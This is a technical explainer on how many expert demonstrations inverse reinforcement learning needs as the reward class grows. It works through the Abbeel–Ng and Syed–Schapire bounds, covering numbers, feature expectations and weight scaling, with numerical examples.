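# How the data needed for inverse reinforcement learning grows with the size of the reward class

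## What is being counted, and what is the dimension of a reward class?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal of an agent, called "the expert", from a record of its behaviour. The goal is represented by a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the question back to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost by watching an optimal controller. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, wrote early algorithms for the version used in machine learning. The method is useful in practice because people often perform a task well without being able to write down what they are optimising. For example, Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe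 how a competent driver trades off speed, following distance and choice of lane but could not state the exact weights.

Before learning starts, the designer has to decide which reward functions to consider. Including more of them makes it less likely that the true reward is left out, but may require more data. How much more depends on what the designer wants from the data and which kinds of data count toward the total.

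### The decision problem and its reverse

A Markov decision process models sequential choices using S states, A actions and transition probabilities, called the dynamics, which give the chance of landing in each state after taking a given action in a given state. The future is limited either by a horizon H, the number of steps in an episode, or by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. A policy assigns probabilities to the actions in each state, and its return is the expected total reward, discounted if there is a γ. Planning finds the policy with the highest return for given dynamics and a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the policy or samples of it.

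In inverse reinforcement learning, many rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) gives an example with one state, one step and three actions: eat a muffin, a cake or a soup. The expert chooses optimally and eats the muffin. If a reward is written as three numbers in that order, then (1, 0, 0), (1, 0.9, −1) and (1, −1, 0.9) all explain the choice. So does (0, 0, 0), which makes all three meals equally good. A reward explains the choice whenever its first number is at least as large as the other two. By symmetry, this is true of a third of all triples with values between −1 and 1. More demonstrations don't narrow the set, because each one shows the expert eating the muffin again, and none shows whether the expert would prefer cake or soup if there were no muffin.

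Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not affect behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) uses a convention to remove that part, picking one representative from each family of equivalent rewards. In the example, one could exclude constant rewards and fix the muffin at 1 and the worst meal at 0. The remaining meal could still have any value between those two.

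An expert who randomises reveals more about the reward than one who does not. Cao and colleagues study an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, and who therefore takes better actions more often but never rules out the others. A table of rewards over states and actions has SA entries. Even a policy known exactly gives only S(A − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one, so S numbers remain free. With a single state, as in the choice of meals, the free number is a constant added to every meal's reward. With many states there is one free number per state, and these numbers can change which action is best once the dynamics change. More demonstrations of the same kind do not determine them, but on Cao and colleagues' analysis, watching the same expert under a second discount factor or in a sufficiently different environment fixes the reward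 up to a constant.

### Three ways to measure a reward class

The reward class, written R, is the set of reward functions the learner considers. Its dimension is the number of free parameters in one reward function.

The smallest classes in common use are weighted sums of features. In Abbeel and Ng's setting, the designer supplies k features of a state, each between 0 and 1, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. This class has dimension k. One of their test problems is a 128 by 128 grid, which they divide into 64 square blocks with one feature per block, so k = 64. A reward that varies inside a block lies outside this class. The representation error is the largest gap between the true reward and the closest reward in the class. More data reduces the estimation error, which comes from having finitely many samples, but not the representation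 error.

The arbitrary table, at the other end, has a separate number for each state and action. The same grid has 16,384 states, so the dimension SA is 65,536. If the reward may also change from one step to the next over, say, 100 steps, the dimension SAH is about 6.6 million. Apart from the limit on the weights, a table is a feature class with one indicator feature per entry, so making the blocks smaller can increase the number of parameters from 64 to 65,536.

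Parameter counts work less well for a class such as the functions a neural network can compute, because many parameter settings give the same function. Theorists then use the covering number, which is the smallest number of functions needed so that every member of the class lies within a distance ε of at least one of them. Distance usually means the largest difference between two functions at any state and action. For the class of tables with d entries between 0 and 1, about 1/(2ε) values spaced 2ε apart cover each entry, so about (1/(2ε))^d tables cover the class. No smaller number can cover it, because each table covers a volume of at most (2ε)^d out of a total of 1. With three meals and ε = 0.05, the covering number is 1,000.

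The covering number grows very fast, which is why bounds contain its logarithm. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) gives this logarithm as order SA log(1/ε) for a full table, which is about 151,000 on the grid at ε = 0.05. For the 64 block features, a standard volume argument bounds the covering number by (1 + 2/ε)^k, and the logarithm of that bound is about 238. The logarithm of the covering number is therefore roughly the parameter count times a factor that grows slowly as ε shrinks, and the two measures agree up to that factor where both apply.

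Theorems differ in which set they cover. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026), an analysis of imitation by adversarial training, assumes finite covering numbers for the reward class and, separately, for the class of value functions (the expected future reward from each state). *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023) covers only the value functions from which it generates the rewards that explain the expert's behavior. The logarithm of the covering number is then at most of order S log(H/ε), with no factor of A, although each reward has SAH entries.

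### Four goals

A learner can use demonstrations for at least four purposes, and each has its own theorems.

The most modest goal is to find a policy whose return under the true reward, whatever it is, nearly matches the expert's. Abbeel and Ng prove such a guarantee but note that their algorithm may never recover the true reward. In the choice of meals, one demonstration is enough for the learner to choose the muffin, even though it knows nothing about cake.

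Another task is to find a single reward that explains the expert, meaning one under which the expert's policy is optimal. Without further conditions this is trivial, since the zero reward always qualifies, as Zhao and colleagues note. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make it nontrivial by assuming that some reward makes the expert's action better than every alternative by a fixed margin. They also require the reward to explain the expert under the true dynamics, even though the learner has only estimated them.

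One can also estimate the set of all rewards that explain the behavior, called the feasible reward set. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) studies how many samples this takes. In the meals example, this set is the third of all triples described above.

The remaining goal is to score rewards that someone else proposes. Lazzati and colleagues define a reward's non-compatibility as how far the expert's policy falls short of optimal under that reward. The reward (0.99, 1, 0) does not explain the expert's choice of the muffin, but its non-compatibility is only 0.01, while that of (0, 1, 0) is 1. The feasible set excludes both rewards without distinguishing between them.

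A bound for one of these goals usually does not carry over to another. A learner can match the expert's return without finding a reward that explains the expert, and planning with a reward that does explain the expert may not match the expert's return. The zero reward, for example, explains any expert because it makes every policy optimal. An accurate estimate of the feasible set contains some reward close to the true one but does not identify which, and Metelli and colleagues list as an open question how their guarantee relates to a single reward picked by a particular rule. Estimating the feasible set can also take far more data than scoring a reward. In linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in d known features, Lazzati and colleagues prove that estimating the feasible set can require at least one query of the expert per state. Scoring a reward in the same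 problems takes a number of samples that depends on d but not on the number of states.

The symbol ε also changes meaning between bounds, so two theorems with the same ε may give quite different guarantees. In a bound for matching the expert, ε is a difference in return, summed over the whole episode. In Metelli and colleagues' main bounds, it is the largest error in any single entry of the reward table, and an error of that size can reduce the return by an amount of order Hε.

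### Two budgets

A demonstration is one trajectory recorded from the expert, and m is the number of demonstrations. An environment sample is a transition or an episode that the learner collects itself to learn the dynamics, and n is the number of environment samples. The two rarely take the same effort to collect. A demonstration takes the expert's time, whereas a simulator, if there is one, can produce environment samples with almost no effort.

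Papers do not use m and n consistently. Abbeel and Ng use m for the number of demonstrations, and they assume a planning algorithm that can solve the problem for any reward. Komanduru and Honorio also write m, but they take the expert's policy as known and use their samples to estimate the transition probabilities of every action, so their m corresponds to our n. In Metelli and colleagues' setting, each query returns both a next state and an expert action, but the main bounds assume a known expert, so only the dynamics have to be learned. Lazzati and colleagues report a separate number for each budget, which is by far the easiest form to use.

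The number of samples needed to learn the dynamics also depends on the kind of access. With a generative model, the learner names any state and action and receives a sample of the next state. With access by whole episodes (a "forward model"), it begins at a start state and must reach a state before it can sample there. If the best policy for reaching some state gets there in one episode out of a thousand, a single visit takes about a thousand episodes, compared with one query of a generative model. Komanduru and Honorio handle this by assuming that every state is reachable from the start with probability at least α, and their sample count grows as 1/α. Metelli and colleagues point out that with episodes one has to weaken the guarantee by weighting errors by how often a policy can visit each state, since no learner can be accurate about states it almost never sees. Zhao and colleagues also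 treat the harder offline case, in which the learner receives a fixed dataset and cannot choose where to sample. Comparing counts across these settings also requires converting units, because an episode contains H transitions and a query returns one.

### How to read a bound

Most of the positive results are PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees, meaning that the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose the expert picks the muffin with some unknown probability, and we want to estimate that probability to within ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, log(2/δ)/(2ε²) demonstrations are enough. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 185. Halving ε raises the number to 738, while making δ ten times smaller raises it only to 300. In most of the theory, the number of demonstrations follows this same pattern of 1/ε² times a logarithm of 1/δ.

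A guarantee of this kind is an upper bound: so many samples are enough, though a better algorithm or a better proof might manage with fewer. A minimax lower bound closes off that hope. It is a number of samples that no algorithm can beat on the hardest problem of a given kind, although easier problems may need far less. For the feasible set, with a generative model and dynamics that may differ from step to step, Metelli and colleagues prove that any PAC algorithm needs, on some problem, at least

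(1/1024) · (H³SA/ε²) · (½ log(1/δ) + S/5)

samples on average. The constant in front is an artefact of the proof and nobody should plan with it. The shape is informative. The cost is linear in the number of actions. The bracket holds two terms, and with 100 states and δ = 0.01 they are about 2.3 and 20, so the term in S dominates and the total grows as S². The confidence term would overtake it only for δ below about 10⁻¹⁷. If the dynamics are the same at every step, H³ drops to H², because samples from different steps then inform one another.

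In discounted problems, 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the horizon H. It is the largest possible return when each reward is at most 1, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps. Recorded trajectories are finite, and Abbeel and Ng give the length at which cutting them off introduces an error of at most ε. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, that length is 688 steps, much longer than the nominal 100.

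High powers of H or 1/(1 − γ) can make a bound look hopeless, partly because ε is measured in the same units as the return. At γ = 0.99, a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, but returns run up to 100, so ε = 0.1 requires an accuracy of one part in a thousand. If one part in a hundred is enough, a designer can set ε = 1, which cuts any bound proportional to 1/ε² by a factor of 100.

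## How many demonstrations match an expert whose reward is a weighted sum of k features?

If the true reward is a weighted sum of k features that the designer supplies, a learner needs to estimate only k averages from the demonstrations to match the expert's return, however many states there are. Abbeel and Ng proved that on the order of k log k demonstrations are enough. Three years later, Syed and Schapire proved a bound that grows only as log k in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. The difference comes from how one measures the error in the k averages.

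### Why the learner can ignore the weights

In Abbeel and Ng's reward class, the reward of a state s is w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists its k features and w is a fixed weight vector that the learner never sees. The return of a policy π is the expected sum of γ^t w · φ(s_t) over all steps t. Since w is the same at every step, one can take it outside the sum:

return of π = w · μ(π), where μ(π) = E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)].

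The policy's feature expectations, μ(π), are a vector of the expected discounted total of each feature. On the 128 by 128 grid with 64 blocks, each entry is the expected discounted number of steps the policy spends in one block. With γ = 0.99, the 64 entries add up to 100.

Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same return under every reward in the class. If the match is only approximate, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the difference in return by the Euclidean length of the weight vector w times the Euclidean distance between the two vectors of feature expectations. The length of w is at most 1, because the absolute values of its entries add up to at most 1. So a policy whose feature expectations lie within distance ε of the expert's has a return within ε of the expert's under every reward in the class.

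When the features describe states, the learner can compute the totals from a record of the states the expert visited, without seeing the expert's actions.

### Finding a policy that matches

The learner still has to find a policy with the right feature expectations, and it cannot try them all, since there are A^S deterministic policies. Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm relies on a planner instead. The algorithm keeps a current point, which is the vector of feature expectations of some mixture of the policies found so far, and repeats these steps:

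1. Take as weights the difference between the expert's feature expectations and the current point.
2. Plan for the reward with those weights, and compute the feature expectations of the resulting policy.
3. Move the current point along the straight line towards the new policy's feature expectations, stopping at the spot closest to the expert's.

It ends when the distance to the expert is at most ε.

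In one example, an agent in a world with two rooms chooses a room at the start and stays there, and each room has its own feature. With γ = 0.99, the expert averages 60 discounted steps in room A and 40 in room B. The learner starts with the policy that always chooses A, whose discounted step counts are (100, 0). Subtracting these from the expert's counts gives reward weights of (−40, 40), so the planner chooses room B, with counts of (0, 100). The line between these two points passes through (60, 40), so the learner matches the expert exactly by choosing A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. It does this even though the weights it used penalise room A, which the expert visits more often.

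A mixture like this one picks a policy at random at the start and follows it throughout. It never needs more than k + 1 policies. The mixture can also be converted into a single policy that randomises at each step. In each state, the new policy picks actions in proportion to how often the mixture is expected to take them there, as given by the mixture's occupancy measure, and its feature expectations are the same. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, restate this result and show that the projection algorithm is an instance of the Frank–Wolfe method, a 1956 procedure that minimises a convex function over a convex set by solving a series of linear problems. In the projection algorithm, each linear problem is a planning problem.

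### The bound of order k log k

So far the learner has known the expert's feature expectations exactly. In practice it estimates them by averaging over m demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's Theorem 2 states that the learner's return is within ε of the expert's, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · log(2k/δ).

The proof starts with a single feature. In one demonstration, the discounted total of a feature lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying it by 1 − γ gives a number between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that an average of m such numbers misses its expectation by more than τ:

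P((1 − γ)|μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ| > τ) ≤ 2 exp(−2τ²m).

Here μᵢ is the true expectation of feature i and μ̂ᵢ is its estimate. The inequality holds even though the steps within a demonstration depend heavily on one another, because it only requires separate demonstrations to be independent.

The chance that at least one of the k feature estimates is off by more than τ is at most the sum of the k separate chances, which is 2k exp(−2τ²m). This union bound holds however correlated the features are. To keep the sum at most δ, the learner needs m ≥ log(2k/δ)/(2τ²) demonstrations, so at a fixed accuracy τ the number needed grows only with the logarithm of k.

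The last step converts the largest error into a Euclidean distance, which is at most √k · η if each of the k errors is at most η. Abbeel and Ng allow a distance of ε/2 for the estimate and leave the other ε/2 for the algorithm, which stops a little short of its target. The error in each feature must therefore be at most ε/(2√k), so τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k). Substituting this into 1/(2τ²) gives 2k/(ε(1 − γ))², the factor in the theorem.

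The logarithm therefore comes from having k estimates that could each go wrong. The factor k in front comes entirely from squaring the √k in the last step.

The estimated feature expectations are averages over a limited number of runs, so there may be no policy that matches them exactly. The proof printed with the paper fully covers only the case where such a policy exists, and Abbeel and Ng refer to a longer version for the rest.

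### Why the factor k can go

Suppose there are 100 features and the estimate is too high by 0.5 in every one of them. The Euclidean distance between the estimate and the truth is then 5. The error in the return is at most 0.5, because weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1 can do no worse than average the individual errors. For the return to be wrong by 5, the weights would have to be 0.1 on each feature, and their absolute values would add up to 10. No reward in the class has such weights. In general,

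|w · (μ̂ − μ)| ≤ (sum of |wᵢ|) × (largest |μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ|),

so for this class the largest error is all that matters, and the conversion to Euclidean distance throws away a factor of √k.

Syed and Schapire use this fact in a game where the learner chooses a mixture of policies and an adversary then chooses the weights that make the learner look worst compared with the expert. Features lie between −1 and 1. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the adversary's best choice is to put all the weight on the feature where the learner falls furthest short. The algorithm approaches the solution in rounds, increasing the weight on features where the learner is behind and then planning again.

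Their Theorem 2 requires

m ≥ (2 / (ε′(1 − γ))²) · ln(2k/δ), with ε′ at most ε/3.

This number follows from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. A feature between −1 and 1 has twice the range of one between 0 and 1, which weakens Hoeffding's bound to 2 exp(−τ²m/2). Over k features, the chance that at least one estimate is off by τ or more is at most 2k exp(−τ²m/2). Setting τ = ε′(1 − γ) and solving for m gives the expression in the theorem. No step converts to Euclidean distance, so k appears only inside the logarithm.

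The division by three accounts for three losses of up to ε′ each. The first arises because the learner plays the game against the estimated expert, which can lower the value of the game. The second arises because the learner solves the game only approximately, and the third from comparing the result with the real expert instead of the estimated one.

Syed and Schapire also subtract terms from ε, before dividing by three to get ε′, for an imperfect planner, inexact feature expectations of the learner's own policies, cut-off demonstrations, and the representation error. For example, if γ = 0.99, ε = 10 and each demonstration stops after 530 steps, the cut-off introduces an error of about 0.5. The formula counts this error twice, so ε′ falls from 3.33 to 3 and the required number of demonstrations rises by 23%.

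Syed and Schapire write that they believe the smaller count applies to both their algorithm and the projection algorithm, and they credit a personal communication from Abbeel. Much of the argument also works for the projection algorithm. If it gets within ε/2 of the estimated feature expectations, and none of those estimates is off by more than ε/2, its policy's return is within ε of the expert's. This takes only 2/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ) demonstrations, which is the 2004 bound without its leading factor of k.

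In the difficult case, no policy has the estimated feature expectations, and the projection algorithm approaches the achievable point closest to them in Euclidean distance. In an unfavourable geometry, the largest error in any one feature at that point can be about √k times the largest error in the estimate. A learner that instead minimised the largest difference from the estimate in any one feature would avoid this problem, because the expert's own feature expectations are achievable and lie close to the estimate in every feature. The belief is therefore plausible but unproven.

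### The numbers

Let ε(1 − γ) = 0.1, so that the learner may lose a tenth of the largest possible return. With γ = 0.99, this means ε = 10 out of 100. Let δ = 0.05, and assume that the planner is exact and demonstrations are not cut short. The two theorems then give the following numbers of demonstrations.

| Features k | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,900 | 8,600 |
| 10 | 12,000 | 10,800 |
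| 64 | 100,000 | 14,100 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 million | 19,100 |

The logarithms are identical, so the ratio between the columns is exactly k/9. The older bound is smaller when there are fewer than nine features, but I would not draw any conclusion from this.

The gap at small k exists because Syed and Schapire allow a wider range of feature values and split the error into three parts. If features lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality cuts the number of demonstrations they require to a quarter, which is 2,700 at k = 10 and 4,800 at k = 1,000.

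Going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies the 2004 bound by 177 and the newer one by 1.77. Under the newer bound, the number of demonstrations grows much faster with the required accuracy than with the number of features. Adding those 990 features increases it about as much as reducing the allowed error by a quarter.

Syed and Schapire's non-negative weights require the designer to know whether each feature is good or bad. A designer who doesn't know can include every feature and its negative, plus one feature that is always zero, for 2k + 1 in total. At k = 1,000, this raises the number of demonstrations from 19,100 to 20,300. Fewer would suffice, because the estimate of a negated feature is wrong exactly when the estimate of the original is. The limit on the sum of the weights matters far more than the restriction on their signs, and other limits can reintroduce a factor of k in the number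 of demonstrations.

A bound of the same form holds when the objective is the average reward per step over an unlimited run instead of a discounted total. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning*, prove that (18/ε²) · log(2k/δ) samples of the expert are enough. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 this gives the same numbers as the right-hand column, but a sample here is one state from the expert's long-run distribution, not a trajectory. To draw one without bias, they simulate the expert from every state until all the runs have merged. Each draw takes on the order of S times the mixing time in simulated steps, where S is the number of states and the mixing time is roughly how long the starting state continues to affect where the expert is. On a grid with 16,384 states, drawing 10,800 samples therefore takes far more than 10,800 queries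 to the expert.

### Iterations are a separate count

The number of iterations also fell from order k log k to order log k, which makes it easy to mistake one improvement for the other. Abbeel and Ng prove that their algorithm stops after a number of iterations of order

(k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · log(k / (ε(1 − γ))).

Syed and Schapire's algorithm needs 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²) iterations, which is about 28,000 at k = 1,000 with the accuracy used in the table. Each iteration solves a planning problem and reuses the same demonstrations, so it takes computer time but no more of the expert's time. If the learner estimates the feature expectations of its own policies by simulation, each iteration also uses environment samples.

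Two later papers reduce the computation further, but not the number of demonstrations. In their Frank–Wolfe paper, Zahavy and colleagues add steps that remove weight from poor policies in the mixture, so that for a given problem the number of iterations grows only as log(1/ε). In *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, Ambainis and Lim (2025) use a quantum computer to reduce the time per iteration quadratically in k and A, but with a worse dependence on ε and γ.

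### The gridworld experiment

Abbeel and Ng measured how many demonstrations their algorithm needs on the 128 by 128 grid. The agent tries to move in one of four directions, but 30% of the time it makes a random move instead. Each of the 64 blocks has a 0.1 probability of carrying any reward, so a typical instance has six or seven blocks with reward. The expert follows the optimal policy. Abbeel and Ng varied the number of demonstrations up to 100,000 and averaged the results over 20 random instances.

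Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with three simpler methods. The first repeats the expert's action in any state where it has seen the expert and acts at random elsewhere. The other two learn a single rule for each block: one copies the expert's mix of actions there, and the other always takes the expert's most common action. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm came close to the expert's return with only a few demonstrations, while the first method needed far more demonstrations. The two block methods did better than the first method initially but never reached the expert's return, because one rule per block cannot express a good route.

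In another version, Abbeel and Ng told the algorithm which blocks had non-zero weight, but not the weights themselves. It then needed fewer demonstrations, which is consistent with both bounds. Reducing k from 64 to 6 lowers the 2004 bound from 100,000 to 6,600 and Syed and Schapire's from 14,100 to 9,900. The experiment compared only two sets of features, so it cannot show whether the need for data grows as k log k or as log k. Besides reducing k, the hint also frees the learner from matching the time the expert spends in blocks with zero weight.

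Part of the gap between a few demonstrations and 100,000 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for every feature varying as much as a number between 0 and 1 can. Block features cannot all vary that much, because the agent is always in exactly one block. After multiplying by 1 − γ, the 64 totals in a demonstration add up to 1, so their variances add up to at most 1. The typical Euclidean error of the estimate from m demonstrations is therefore at most 1/√m, however many blocks there are. About 400 demonstrations bring it down to 0.05, the accuracy the proof requires in this example. This is a typical error and not a 95% guarantee, but it suggests that the factor k is mostly slack on this grid.

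The experiment also makes the algorithm look a little better than it is, because Abbeel and Ng report the return of the best policy the algorithm produced, and picking that policy requires knowing the true reward. In their driving simulation, where no true reward existed, they chose a policy by inspection. They used 15 features and a single two-minute demonstration for each of five driving styles. The learner imitated every style recognisably, but not always closely. In the style that aims to hit other cars, the demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy spent 32%.

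### What the theorems assume

Both theorems assume that the dynamics are known and a planner is available. They also assume that the chosen features can express the true reward, at least approximately, and that the demonstrations are independent runs whose starting states come from the same distribution the learner will face.

Neither theorem requires the expert to be optimal. The guarantee compares the learner with the expert, so it is weak when the expert is poor. With the projection algorithm, a poor expert also produces a poor learner, because matching feature expectations reproduces the expert's faults along with its skills. Syed and Schapire demonstrated this in a driving simulator with an expert who drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The expert and the projection algorithm both had 2.23 collisions per second, while Syed and Schapire's own algorithm drove at medium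 speed with no collisions.

The learner could drive at medium speed without collisions, despite the bad expert, because the signs of the features already specified that collisions are bad and speed is good. Syed and Schapire's guarantee adds the value of the game to the expert's return, and this value is positive whenever some policy beats the expert on every feature. They also ran a version with no demonstrations, which looks for the policy with the best return under the worst possible weights. It also drove at medium speed with no collisions, so the bad expert's demonstrations had apparently contributed very little. If the designer includes each feature along with its negative, the value of the game drops to zero and the learner goes back to copying the expert.

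Known dynamics are a much stronger assumption. Syed and Schapire sketch the case where the learner must also estimate the transition probabilities from the expert's demonstrations. The learner uses its estimates only for state-action pairs that the expert visits often, and treats all other pairs as leading to a dead state. Their sketch gives a requirement on the order of S³A/ε³ demonstrations, up to logarithms and a smaller term. On the grid, S³A alone is about 1.8 × 10¹³. The argument is rough, but the number of demonstrations depends on S, unlike the bounds for known dynamics. A learner with a simulator can avoid this problem by using environment samples to estimate the dynamics and demonstrations to estimate only the k feature averages.

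## What replaces the number of features when the reward class is larger or not linear?

With linear rewards, the learner only has to estimate k feature averages from the demonstrations, because those averages determine the expert's return under every reward in the class. Other classes may not have a small set of averages that does this. The learner then has to estimate the expert's return under every reward in the class at once, and the number of demonstrations it needs depends on the estimate with the largest error.

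### The uniform deviation

For a reward r, let J_E(r) be the expert's true return and Ĵ_E(r) its estimate, the average total reward along the m demonstrations. The uniform deviation is the largest gap between the two over the class:

D = max over r in R of |Ĵ_E(r) − J_E(r)|.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds this gap for a single reward chosen in advance. The maximum gap over a class is larger because some rewards will favour states that the demonstrations happened to visit too often.

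Suppose the learner knows the dynamics, so it can compute the return J_π(r) of any policy π. It picks the policy π̂ with the smallest worst-case gap to the estimated expert, which is the maximum of Ĵ_E(r) − J_π(r) over the class. If the true reward r* is in the class, then

J_E(r*) − J_π̂(r*) ≤ D + Ĵ_E(r*) − J_π̂(r*)

≤ D + max_r [Ĵ_E(r) − J_π̂(r)]

≤ D + max_r [Ĵ_E(r) − J_E(r)] ≤ 2D.

The last line holds because π̂ has the smallest worst-case gap of any policy the learner could have chosen, including the expert's. So the learner loses at most 2D compared with the expert. The proof needs neither linear rewards nor an optimal expert. If the algorithm doesn't fully minimize the worst-case gap, the shortfall adds to this bound.

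*On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) treats the worst-case gap as a distance between policies, with the reward class determining which distance. For linear rewards, it is a distance between feature expectations. For rewards that change by at most one unit per unit of distance between situations, it is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one policy's visits into the other's. With a small class, many different policies are at distance zero from each other. This reduces the data needed and does no harm as long as the true reward is in the class.

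### Four classes compared

Multiplying every return by 1 − γ rescales it so that a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1. The earlier examples used an accuracy of ε = 0.1 on this scale. The learner loses at most ε if D is at most ε/2.

The simplest class is a list of N candidate rewards with values between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, applied to N rewards instead of k features, show that m ≥ (2/ε²) · log(2N/δ) demonstrations are enough. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, going from a thousand candidates to a million raises this bound from about 2,100 to about 3,500.

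Weighted sums of k features form an infinite class, but the same bound holds with k in place of N if the features lie between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The error in any weighted sum is then at most the largest error in a single feature, as in Syed and Schapire's proof.

Now suppose the weight vector and the feature vector each have Euclidean length at most 1. D is then at most the Euclidean distance between the true and estimated feature expectations. Each demonstration contributes a vector of length at most 1, so the expected squared distance between the average of m such vectors and its mean is at most 1/m, whatever the number of dimensions. Replacing one demonstration moves the average by at most 2/m. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to functions of independent samples, then gives

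D ≤ (1 + √(2 log(1/δ))) / √m

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of features does not appear. Block features satisfy the length condition, because the agent is always in exactly one block and its feature vector has length 1.

For arbitrary tables with entries between 0 and 1, the most misleading reward is 1 wherever the demonstrations overstate the expert's visits and 0 everywhere else. D is therefore half the total absolute difference between the true and estimated occupancy measures, scaled so that each adds up to 1. If the expert spends a share d(s, a) of its time on a pair, the estimate of that share has an expected error of at most √(d(s, a)/m). Adding these errors over the V pairs that the expert ever visits gives at most √(V/m), by Cauchy–Schwarz. McDiarmid's inequality again supplies the confidence term:

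D ≤ (√V + √(2 log(1/δ))) / (2√m).

The next table gives the number of demonstrations that guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 with probability 95%.

| Reward class | Growth of m | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| List of N rewards | log N | 2,100 for N = 1,000 |
| k features, absolute weights sum to at most 1 | log k | 1,600 for k = 64; 2,100 for k = 1,000 |
| k features, both Euclidean lengths at most 1 | no k | 4,800 for any k |
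| Arbitrary table, V pairs visited | V | 50,000 for V = 400; 1.7 million for V = 16,384 |

A deterministic expert takes one action in each state, so on the 128 by 128 grid V is at most 16,384, although the table has 65,536 entries. Rarely visited pairs also add little to the sum. An expert who keeps to a narrow route therefore needs much less data to match than you would expect from the size of the table.

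D itself grows with V. If an expert in a one-step problem spreads its choices evenly over V pairs, D is typically about 0.4 · √(V/m). A large D only weakens this guarantee, but does not prove that the learner does badly or that every other method needs as many demonstrations.

### The scale of the weights

The demonstration counts in the table depend on how large the weights can be as well as on the number of parameters. With one indicator feature per state-action pair, the grid has k = 65,536 features. If the absolute weights add up to at most 1, about 3,000 demonstrations are enough. If each weight can be as large as 1, the class is the arbitrary table, which takes 1.7 million demonstrations for a deterministic expert. Both classes have the same number of parameters, but the absolute weights can add up to 65,536 in the arbitrary table.

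Some useful reward classes fall in between. Multiplying every reward in a class by B also multiplies D by B, so the learner needs B² times as many demonstrations. If a reward has at most ten non-zero entries, each at most 1, its weights add up to at most 10. The learner therefore needs about 300,000 demonstrations, about a sixth of the number for an arbitrary table, even if the designer does not know which ten entries matter.

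The Euclidean bound is just as sensitive to scale. In a one-step problem where each of k features is an independent coin toss, 0 or 1, the feature vector can have length √k, and the squared error of the estimated averages is k/(4m) on average. Keeping this error fixed requires m to grow in proportion to k. Part of this growth occurs only because rewards can be as large as √k, which makes an error of 0.1 a smaller share of their range. If ε also grew as √k, the number of demonstrations would stay the same.

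The number of features can also reappear in the bound when the range of rewards stays the same. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) keep rewards between −1 and 1 and feature vectors within length 1, but they let the weight vector have length up to √d, where d is the number of features. This limit allows arbitrary tables, where d = SA, since a table whose entries are all 1 has a weight vector of length √(SA). Their algorithm estimates the expert's return for every reward in the class from order H³d/ε² demonstrations for linear rewards and H³SA/ε² for tables, up to logarithms. Here ε is again measured in units of an H-step return, which accounts for two of the three factors of H. The third appears to be unnecessary, because adding up the occupancy errors over H steps, as above, gives order H²SA/ε².

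Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, argue that guarantees of this kind presuppose the right scaling of the features. Their example has two features with equal true weights of √2/2. The expert's feature expectations are (0, x) for some positive x, and the learner's fall short by ε in the first feature only. (The paper prints the learner's second entry as 0, but its calculation requires x.) Now rescale the features by λ₁ and λ₂. The learner's return divided by the expert's becomes

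1 − (λ₁/λ₂) · ε/x,

which can be arbitrarily negative. With x = 1 and ε = 0.1, the learner earns 90% of the expert's return if the scales are equal. If the first feature really counts a hundred times as much as the designer assumed, the ratio is −9.

The theorems remain valid, but this example violates their assumption about the length of the weight vector. In the designer's units, the true weights are about 70.7 and 0.7, so the vector is about 70 times longer than the reward class allows. A designer who allows for such weights needs about 5,000 times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee. The limit on the weights is therefore an assumption about which features could matter and how much, and demonstrations do not verify it.

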